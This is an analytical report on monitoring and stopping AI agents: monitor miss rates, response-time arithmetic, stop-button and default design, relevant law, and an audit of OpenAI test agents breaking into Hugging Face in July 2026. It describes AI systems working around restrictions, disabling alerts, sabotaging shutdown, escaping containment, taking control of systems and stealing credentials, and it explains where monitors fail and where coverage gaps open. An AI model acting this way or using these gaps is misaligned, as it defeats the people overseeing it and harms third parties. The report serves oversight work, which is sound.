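In a real case from September, stopping the model took much longer. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started looking at it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work as expected, staff were unsure whether to end the run, and somebody ended it by hand only after two and a half hours. A safety case that relied on the automatic stop would have underestimated the response time by more than two hours, even though the monitor worked.

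OpenAI also uses pauses. After an internal model worked around its restrictions, the company added monitoring that can pause a session and notify the user, according to its July 2026 account, quoted on the blog thezvi. When OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It is now working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would give reviewers more time to deal with slow-moving problems but would not help with harm that happens in the first half hour.

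Blocking an action before it runs removes the need to halt it in time. After Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to the company's containment and monitoring. According to Raftari, the changes include classifiers (models that sort actions into safe and suspicious) that block suspicious tool calls in real time, end the task and alert people. If the classifier checks each call before it runs, a slow check delays the agent but doesn't let harm through, so the only dangerous errors are the calls it wrongly allows.

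### Monitors that approve actions in a person's place

Auto mode decides whether most of Claude Code's riskier actions may go ahead, so the user no longer sees a request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and networks, and a separate agent decides whether it may do something outside. According to the paper, the sandbox keeps the same limits and only the reviewer changes. Those limits still contain some of the harm if the reviewing agent is wrong.

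How often auto mode is wrong depends heavily on the test. Anthropic has published several miss rates, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher one from an outside study:

| Harmful or risky actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
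| 1,053 dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous requests (Machine Heart) | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, so part of the variation may come from improvements to it. In Machine Heart's test, many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The 81% therefore includes changes the classifier never checked as well as ones it misjudged.

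The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary mistakes by an agent, because those actions were real. But it comes from only nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

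Anthropic also chose to accept more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. A quick first check missed 6.6% of the real harmful actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check, which reconsiders everything the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This tradeoff makes sense for routine coding, where a false alarm every dozen steps would make the agent tiresome to use. For the few actions that can't be undone, a company might do better to use only the first check and accept the interruptions.

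### The case for counting them

People can't keep up with the agents that companies already run. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents took a step every 3.75 seconds, together they would take 8,000 steps a second. Yan's participants needed about eight seconds to judge a simple action, so checking every step would take 64,000 people working without a break.

This shows that people can't do the job, but not that software can. A company could also run fewer agents, slow them down, or take away their permission to delete things. Those options cost money or reduce output, but the comparison should include them. If the only alternative considered is no check at all, any monitor looks acceptable.

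A better argument is that monitors sometimes outperform the people they replace. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Anthropic then looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

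Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Doing better than users who approve actions out of habit is also a fairly easy test for a monitor, and Anthropic acknowledges that a person who reviews every action carefully may do better than the classifier. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

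Supporters can also point to chemical plants, which rely on automatic shutdowns, and to Britain's nuclear regulator, which prefers automation to people for the first 30 minutes of an accident. But a plant's automatic shutdown usually compares a reading, such as a temperature, with a fixed limit. Engineers can test it repeatedly and expect the same result each time. An AI monitor has to judge what an action means and whether somebody permitted it.

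The closest equivalent to a plant's shutdown is a fixed rule, such as refusing every command that deletes a live database. Such a rule deserves more credit than an AI monitor for the cases it covers. It would not have stopped the agent that copied raw invoice rows into an innocently named file, because no single step broke a rule. AI monitors are worth having because they can sometimes catch cases like that, but the lack of a clear violation also makes their error rates harder to establish.

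### The case against

OpenAI said in March that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor missed in real work. The monitor had flagged every case that employees independently reported, which is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. Any kind of harm that both the monitor and the staff miss is left out of the count.

The miss rates of human reviewers were also unknown until researchers planted errors and counted how many the reviewers missed. Companies can test monitors the same way for much less money, and a safety case needs only a trustworthy upper limit on the miss rate. Choosing what to plant is harder. For instance, Zhang and Xia's system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how many harmful conversations both miss. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI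 systems, also reported several weaknesses that adversarial tests found in Anthropic's internal monitoring, some of which the company has since fixed.

A monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both are versions of the same model. If an agent misreads "clean up" as permission to delete everything, its monitor may too. But a different, weaker model will probably miss more. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two other versions of GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had also tuned the instructions for Sol.

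Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor different information. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, this also worked better than giving it everything. But the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up. A company could also run a second monitor from another developer, but Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can already cost about as much as running the agents.

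People and monitors can have the same blind spots too. Anthropic's totals from the tester study show how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as harmful. Adding a tester to the classifier would have cut the misses from 11% to 10.4%, which hardly justifies a person's time. More attentive reviewers would do better, but a safety case can't assume that they will catch the classifier's misses.

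Gaps in coverage are a more ordinary problem. In March, OpenAI said that its monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic. An outside review later found that around 10% of the traffic the monitor was supposed to cover may have gone unchecked between May and July. If a monitor checks 90% of harmful actions and catches 90% of those it checks, it catches 81% overall. This is the easiest objection to answer, because the company can compare the monitor's records with the agents' own logs. It can also build the system so that no action runs until the monitor has checked it.

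An alert channel isn't independent of an agent that can switch it off. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts without trying to hide anything. It thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered the alerts too.

Monitors can also leave people out of practice. After repeated blocks, auto mode hands decisions back to a user who may not have judged a command for hours, just when the agent is doing something unusual. The Uber operator in Tempe had a similar job, with long uneventful stretches and then an emergency. Regular drills would help. The skill is worth preserving in reviewers who have it, even if people refuse only one dangerous command in seven and so may have little of it overall.

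The broadest objection is that monitoring doesn't address why models attempt prohibited actions. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts monitoring as one layer of protection but objects to relying on it while models keep trying to get around their restrictions, because they will get better at it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly answers this by presenting monitoring as one of several layers, alongside training and containment. It also acknowledges that monitoring depends on how much a model's reasoning and actions reveal. A miss rate measured on one model may therefore be too low an estimate for the next.

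### Why 28% get through

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and a reviewer looks at everything it flags but wrongly clears 20% of the harmful ones. Out of 100 harmful actions, the monitor misses 10 and flags 90. The reviewer clears 18 of those 90, so 28 get through in total. If *m* is the monitor's miss rate and *c* is the share of flagged harmful actions that the reviewer wrongly clears, the share that gets through is

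$$m + (1 - m)\,c = 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.28$$

The formula doesn't include the speed of the monitor or the reviewer. If the monitor took one second and the reviewer two, 28% of the harmful actions would still get through. Delays can only increase that share. If 15% of the correct halts arrive too late, 61 of the 100 actions are stopped in time and 39 cause harm.

The same monitor and reviewer give very different results in other arrangements:

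| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags actions and the reviewer decides on those | 28% |
| The reviewer checks every action, with no monitor | 20% |
| The monitor blocks actions and nobody can overrule it | 10% |
| The monitor blocks actions and the reviewer separately checks all the rest | 2%, if they fail independently |

Adding the monitor as a filter makes things worse here, because the reviewer never sees the ten actions the monitor misses. The filter helps only if a lighter workload makes the reviewer more careful. To bring the overall miss rate below 20%, the reviewer would have to wrongly clear fewer than 11% of the flagged actions. If people had been approving nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did, even a 28% miss rate would be a great improvement.

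The 2% in the last row assumes that the monitor and the reviewer fail independently, as protection layers in process plants must. If the reviewer caught only 5% of the monitor's misses, as the testers did, 9.5% would get through.

In the 28% arrangement, the monitor and reviewer form one chain, like a plant's sensor, alarm and operator. Chemical companies normally assume such a chain fails one time in ten. This one fails almost three times as often, so it shouldn't be credited with that rate. For the chain to qualify, the monitor and reviewer would each have to be wrong no more than about 5% of the time, and the halt would always have to arrive in time.

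### When each kind of monitor deserves credit

A monitor that alerts a person should get credit only as part of the whole chain, from the first log entry to the completed halt. The budget has to use the chain's longest delay during the hours when the agents run, so OpenAI's 15 minutes would be too short for work that pages people only in the daytime. Someone allowed to stop the agent must be on duty. Before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, monitoring detected suspicious activity but nobody stopped the evaluation. Drills with planted actions should measure how often the whole chain fails.

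A monitor that pauses an action can get credit for the extra time if the pause takes effect before the point of no return, even in the fastest run, and holds the action itself, as the bank's hold does, rather than only the agent. The reviewer's errors still count in full, because a reviewer who has two days to decide instead of two minutes can still be just as wrong.

A monitor that stops actions by itself can count as a separate layer if the agent can't disable it or go around it. Ideally it checks each action before the action runs. If it stops the agent afterwards, its delay plus the stop's delay must be shorter than the fastest run. The company also needs evidence of the miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 10% of a certain kind of harmful action, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 realistic examples. For a limit of 1%, it would need 299 out of 299.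 Until a company has much more evidence than most have published, it is sensible to assume a miss rate of at least 10%.

A monitor that clears actions without human review should meet the strictest conditions, because nobody sees its mistakes. It should make fewer errors than the people it replaces when both judge the same actions, and its mistakes should do little harm or be reversible. A person should still approve payments, deletions of live data and messages to outsiders, as OpenAI and Anthropic advise for consequential work.

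The company should also keep checking a random sample of what the monitor clears. OpenAI already does something similar in part of its system, where another model checks 5% of the activity that passes the first screening more thoroughly. If such a sample turned up three harmful actions, there would probably be about 60 in all the activity that passed. Having people check some of the sample would be better still, because a second model may miss the same things as the first.

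As with reviewers' drills, the company should repeat these tests whenever it changes a model. That includes the monitor's own model, because a new one may miss things the old one caught. Rerunning a few hundred planted actions takes little work compared with training a nuclear crew, so a company has little excuse for reusing last year's miss rate.

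## Designing the stop and the default when nobody answers

To stop an AI system in time, a company needs a working stop button and rules for who may press it, how quickly the command must reach every running copy, what state to leave the system in, and what happens to a pending action if nobody answers. The law sets few of these rules. The EU's AI Act requires a stop function for high-risk systems but sets no time limit, whereas EU rules for trading algorithms require an alert within five seconds.

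### Who may stop the system, and on what evidence

People who are allowed to stop a machine don't always do it. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell and his shirt caught in an escalator, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could use. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked.

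A duty to act may not be enough either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to research that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

An AI agent's mistakes are usually harder to see than a trapped rider, so a company may not want to let everyone stop the agent. As a compromise, it could follow California's refinery rules, which let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Anyone at the company could raise an alarm, and the reviewer on duty could stop the agent without asking a manager. If the reviewer needs a manager's permission, the response-time budget should include the time to reach the manager.

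The company should also write down in advance what evidence is enough to justify a stop. "Stop the agent if it opens a credential unrelated to its task" is easier to follow than "stop the agent if it behaves dangerously". The threshold should depend on how much disruption the stop would cause. A reasonable suspicion is enough to pause one agent for ten minutes, but shutting down a service that a hospital relies on needs stronger evidence.

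The system has to check who is giving the order. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to delete its files, hand over its administrative privileges and shut itself down.

Other agents have resisted being stopped. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. They did this even when told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. These tests were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. That is still far too often for a stop to depend on the agent's cooperation, so the company should be able to stop the agent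 from outside, for example by revoking its credentials or cutting its connection.

### How long the command takes to reach every copy

A stop is complete only when the last copy has stopped. If copy *i* receives the command after *d* seconds and needs another *f* seconds to finish what it is doing, the stop time is

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \max_i\,(d_i + f_i)$$

An average across agents is a poor measure of a stop command, because one copy that keeps running can do all the damage. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 99.9% chance of receiving the command. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent keeps running. The company therefore needs confirmation from every copy, or a list of those that haven't answered. The AI Act requires the companies involved to notify one another of risks and incidents, but Perez points out that nobody has to confirm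 that a system has stopped running.

An agent also depends on several pieces of software and hardware, often run by different companies, and stopping one may leave others working:

| What the company stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to one tool | The agent, which may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
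| The servers running the model | The agent's program, with its earlier requests still in progress |
| The power supply | Messages, payments and other effects outside the system |

Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that people need to find out what happened.

One way to limit the stop time is to make the agent's permission expire. Researchers have proposed building this into AI chips, which would stop working unless somebody periodically renewed their authorisation. A company can do something similar in software by giving each agent a credential that lasts 60 seconds and renewing it automatically. Once the company stops renewing the credentials, every agent loses access within a minute, even if the stop command never reaches it. A service may still finish a request it has already accepted. Every agent also stops if the renewal system breaks down, so this method works only if a sudden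 stop is safe.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook from 2022, asks developers to record how long a rollback or a feature shutoff takes to reach every endpoint. That figure belongs in a response-time budget, preferably measured in a test with as many agents as the company normally runs.

### Leaving the system in a safe state

In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. It was stopped but not in a safe state, because its hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone and its air brakes needed a running locomotive. After a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut the locomotive down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train, which had been stationary for hours, rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

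Stopping an AI agent immediately may be unsafe if it is halfway through a database change. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. A company could offer reviewers the same choice. An immediate stop might take 5 seconds, while a controlled stop that finishes or reverses the current change might take 90. If the agent is deleting live data, the reviewer needs the immediate stop. The budget should use the time for whichever stop the procedure prescribes.

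Sometimes a system should keep going for a while after it is told to stop. On newer trains, if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. But passengers need to know that somebody has received the alarm. When smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track. A reviewer who presses "stop" and sees nothing happen may also try something riskier, so the screen should immediately show that the command has arrived and which agents are still running.

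Before relying on a stop, the company should decide how to:

- cancel scheduled tasks and messages waiting to go out
- finish or reverse changes the agent has only partly made
- keep the logs where the agent can't alter them
- provide essential services without the agent.

Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, rather than restore everything at once.

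### What happens if nobody answers

When an agent asks for approval and nobody replies, it can keep waiting, cancel the action, go ahead or ask someone else. Software companies have chosen quite different defaults.

Temporal makes software for running long tasks reliably. The sample agent in its *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* waits five minutes by default for approval of a risky action. If nobody answers, it finishes without carrying out the action. A developer can also let the agent wait for days or indefinitely, and it uses no computing power while waiting.

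HiveMQ, whose software connects factory equipment, has the opposite default. According to its *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent doesn't ask for approval. If the customer turns approval on but doesn't choose a default, the agent waits five minutes and then acts as if a person had agreed. For high-impact actions, the company recommends waiting ten minutes and then rejecting the action. The customer should set this wait and rejection explicitly and test them, because any approval request without its own setting is approved by default.

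AWS recommends escalating an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, or defaulting to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. It warns that an agent can stall indefinitely without a time limit.

| Default | Example | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Temporal, with no time limit | Waiting does little harm and the request won't go out of date |
| Cancel | Temporal's sample, after 5 minutes | The action could do serious or irreversible harm, and the agent can ask again |
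| Proceed | HiveMQ's fallback, after 5 minutes | The action is easy to reverse, or not acting is more dangerous |
| Escalate | AWS's second reviewer | Enough time remains for another person to judge the action |

A hold can turn into a cancellation by accident. On one AWS service, a badly programmed agent stops answering health checks while it waits for a reviewer, and the service ends the agent's session after 15 minutes.

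The choice between cancelling and proceeding depends on which mistake costs more. Let *p* be the chance that an unanswered action is harmful, *H* the cost if it goes ahead, and *C* the cost of cancelling a legitimate action. Proceeding is cheaper on average if

$$p\,H < (1-p)\,C$$

Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are harmful and cancelling a good one costs $20. If a harmful change to a sensor setting costs $500 to correct, proceeding costs $5 on average and cancelling costs $19.80, so the agent can go ahead. For a deletion that could cost $200,000, proceeding costs $2,000 on average, so the agent should cancel.

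The company should estimate *p* from requests that nobody answered, because these may be more dangerous than the rest. A fault that makes an agent misbehave can also flood reviewers with other alerts. If the notification system fails, a default of proceeding lets every request through. The Metropolitan Railway in London chose the safer default in 1898. Its drivers stopped when they ran over a small warning explosive on the track, and they had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal.

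But cancelling isn't always the safe choice, so the designer has to ask which outcome is safer when nobody answers. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to emergency-stop a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. That is reasonable if the only danger is a batch of faulty products. If the fault could injure a worker, the software should stop the line when nobody answers, just as an automated car stops itself when its driver doesn't respond.

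Escalation uses up the available time and still needs a default in case nobody answers. If a reviewer, a second reviewer and a manager each get 10 minutes in turn, the default applies after 30 minutes. If the action can no longer be stopped after 20 minutes, the manager hears about it too late. If each person independently misses one request in five, all three will miss fewer than one in a hundred. In practice, adding people may help less than that, because they may all be unavailable at the same time, such as at 3 a.m. on a public holiday.

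For work outside staffed hours, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only when people are available, or proceeding after a short wait. It recommends the last option only when acting without approval is tolerable. An agent that can delete records should run only when somebody can answer.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt the systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must halt in a safe state, but the Act doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching it. These obligations don't apply until December 2, 2027 at the earliest, because of the postponement that Gardhouse and colleagues note.

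The Act also requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system they use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Public authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall some systems, but have no power to press the stop button themselves.

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements for a stop in only seven. The seven are the AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the AI Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation, while the others apply to a service or its use. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

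The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts this power would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for using it. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

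These laws contain few deadlines. California gives an AI provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The AI Act sets time limits of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents. Perez found guidance on rollback plans and on turning features off in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but he reports no time limit for either. A company that wants a limit in seconds will have to set its own.

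### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied real incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He fixed the categories beforehand and settled disagreements between the models under written rules. After he removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

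Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80%. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as stopping it. In the other 241 cases, the stop usually came from a company's decision, a regulator, a court or an infrastructure provider. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases.

The models classified 340 of the 972 cases as ones where people could have used an existing stop. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. For agents and other highly autonomous systems, technology was more often missing than authority, in 30 of 35 cases. But only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so this is thin evidence about agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

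The 80% figure doesn't measure how often AI systems in general escape a stop, because people are less likely to report an incident if somebody stopped the system before it did any harm. The split between law and technology also depends on Perez's decision to count harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, even though he recorded that reliably screening such content isn't technically feasible.

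The classifications were also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Their agreement on feasibility scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five. The finding that most of these systems kept running is fairly secure, because resolving the disputed cases differently would raise the share that kept running above 80%. The reasons they kept running are less certain, and Perez doesn't report how long the successful stops took.

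### A five-second rule and a 45-minute stop

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets specific requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. The five-second limit covers only the alert, so the firm still has to work out how long its staff need to assess it.

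Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, partly because it was slow to stop a faulty trading system. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's order, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff when a serious problem developed. It relied on its technology team to find the fault while the system kept sending millions of orders.

If Knight had received an alert after five seconds, taken a minute to decide and stopped trading five seconds later, it would have lost roughly $12 million at the average rate of about $10 million a minute. The estimate is rough because the losses didn't build up evenly and cancelling outstanding orders doesn't undo completed trades. But most of the saving comes from stopping trading before looking for the cause.

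A trading firm can stop its algorithms more easily than most companies can stop their AI agents, because the algorithms mainly do one thing and the firm can list its outstanding orders. An agent may send an email, change a database and start a cloud server in the same minute, and no single command cancels all three. The company could still set a time limit for the alert and for each kind of cancellation.

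### Withdrawing a whole service

Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the U.S. government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. An official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

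Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply. If the 90 minutes ran from the letter's arrival, the deadline was 6:51 p.m. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled both models late that day.

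The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company can stop part of a service only if it has prepared a way to separate that part from the rest. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to be able to cut off a particular account or pattern of use as well as the whole system.

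Ninety minutes is very little time to withdraw a service from hundreds of millions of people, but at the earlier pace of 3.75 seconds a step, an agent that is already doing harm could take 1,440 steps before the deadline. The company therefore needs a faster way to stop individual agents.

Withdrawing a model also interrupts legitimate work. When American regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Customers' agents may similarly need a few minutes to finish or reverse a task, unless letting them continue would be dangerous. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer who had already tested one could have switched to it.

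Restoring the models took far longer than withdrawing them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique that prompted the order in more than 99% of cases, although it also flags more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order, and Anthropic had to restore it separately on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company should agree in advance what evidence would allow a restart, because customers need to know how long their fallback has to last.

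### The harm of a wrongful stop

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

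If that is right, the order interrupted work around the world to remove a capability that people could get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government published no specific finding to support the opposite one. There was still a case for acting quickly, because the underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a government that waited for proof of harm might have acted too late.

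A short stop with a quick review is often the best response to that kind of uncertainty. Perez proposes that emergency orders should give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. The same rules would work inside a company. For example, one reviewer could pause an agent for 30 minutes without anyone else's approval, but a second person would have to look at the evidence before extending the pause. If the suspected harm is irreversible, the agent shouldn't restart automatically when the pause runs out.

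Even small stops can add up to long delays. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Stopping an escalator abruptly can injure the people riding it. Stopping an AI system that schedules hospital staff or controls a water supply could do much more damage, so the company should rehearse the stop and the fallback together.

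Wrongful stops can also make people slower to act next time, especially if the company punishes whoever pressed the button. London's railway byelaws make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which leaves room for an honest mistake. An AI company should protect reviewers in the same way. Otherwise they may wait until they are certain, and the response-time budget would have to include that delay.

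## Auditing a late halt: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI began stopping them eight and a half days after the break-in started. The agents had already been on the internet for three days before the break-in, so people had plenty of time to prevent it. They didn't because on-call staff had let an earlier run continue, and because no alert about the new internet access reached them.

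### Signals and responses

OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, times the main events to the minute. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and logs for METR and the research group Redwood Research, but didn't examine how OpenAI responded. The information about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided therefore comes from the company's own account.

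The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. All times are in UTC.

| When | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission | OpenAI reports none |
| June 27 | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace the scan to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run needn't stop |
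| July 4–5 | Agents overload a shared internal service, and responders find that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and pauses some evaluations |
| July 7 | None reported | OpenAI restarts the evaluations |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face's tools raise signals, but nobody connects them in time |
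| July 13 | Hugging Face has recognised the intrusion | It locks the agents out |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect the incidents |

### Which dates and figures hold up

According to OpenAI's log, the agents reached the internet on July 8, took control of the machine running their test environment on July 9, found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users on July 10, and first got into Hugging Face's live systems on July 11. Some accounts instead say the agents got out on July 9 and compromised Hugging Face from July 10.

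The attack lasted slightly longer than the reported 105 hours. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which runs from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. That is just under 108 hours, of which only about the last 58 came after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected how it described the duration.

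The figure of 17,600 is a sound count of the actions Hugging Face could recover. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613. But 4,914 of those actions happened on July 9 and 10, before the break-in. The count also leaves out much of what the agents did elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

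The companies also disagree about when the agents first ran commands on an outside system. Hugging Face puts it at 04:01 on July 9 and OpenAI at 08:30. The gap doesn't affect an audit that measures delays in days, but it would matter when determining whether a reviewer had three hours or seven.

### Splitting the elapsed time

After a late halt, an investigator can find the step responsible as follows:

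1. Choose the harm and its point of no return.
2. For each signal, record when it appeared, when software raised an alert, when a person looked, what they concluded, when someone ordered a stop and when the last copy stopped.
3. Assign each interval to a step. Where a time is missing, combine the steps on either side of it.
4. Suppose each step in turn had taken no time, and check whether the halt would then have come before the point of no return.

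Here the harm is the break-in at Hugging Face, so the point of no return is 04:38 on July 11. From the agents' return to the internet until OpenAI began stopping them, 281.5 hours passed:

| Step | Hours | If the step had taken no time, the halt would have begun |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and alerting | 276 | 71 hours before the break-in |
| Understanding and decision | 5.6 | 199 hours after it |

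Detection and alerting took 98% of the time. OpenAI's monitoring was weaker than even that figure suggests, because the alert on July 19 concerned the agents' activity inside the company's own systems, not their internet access or the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer.

The stop was also slow to reach every copy. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible. It then found another version still running and shut that down on July 29, ten days after the first stop.

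The result changes if the clock starts on May 26, when staff first saw the behaviour. The 46 days before the break-in then divide like this:

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
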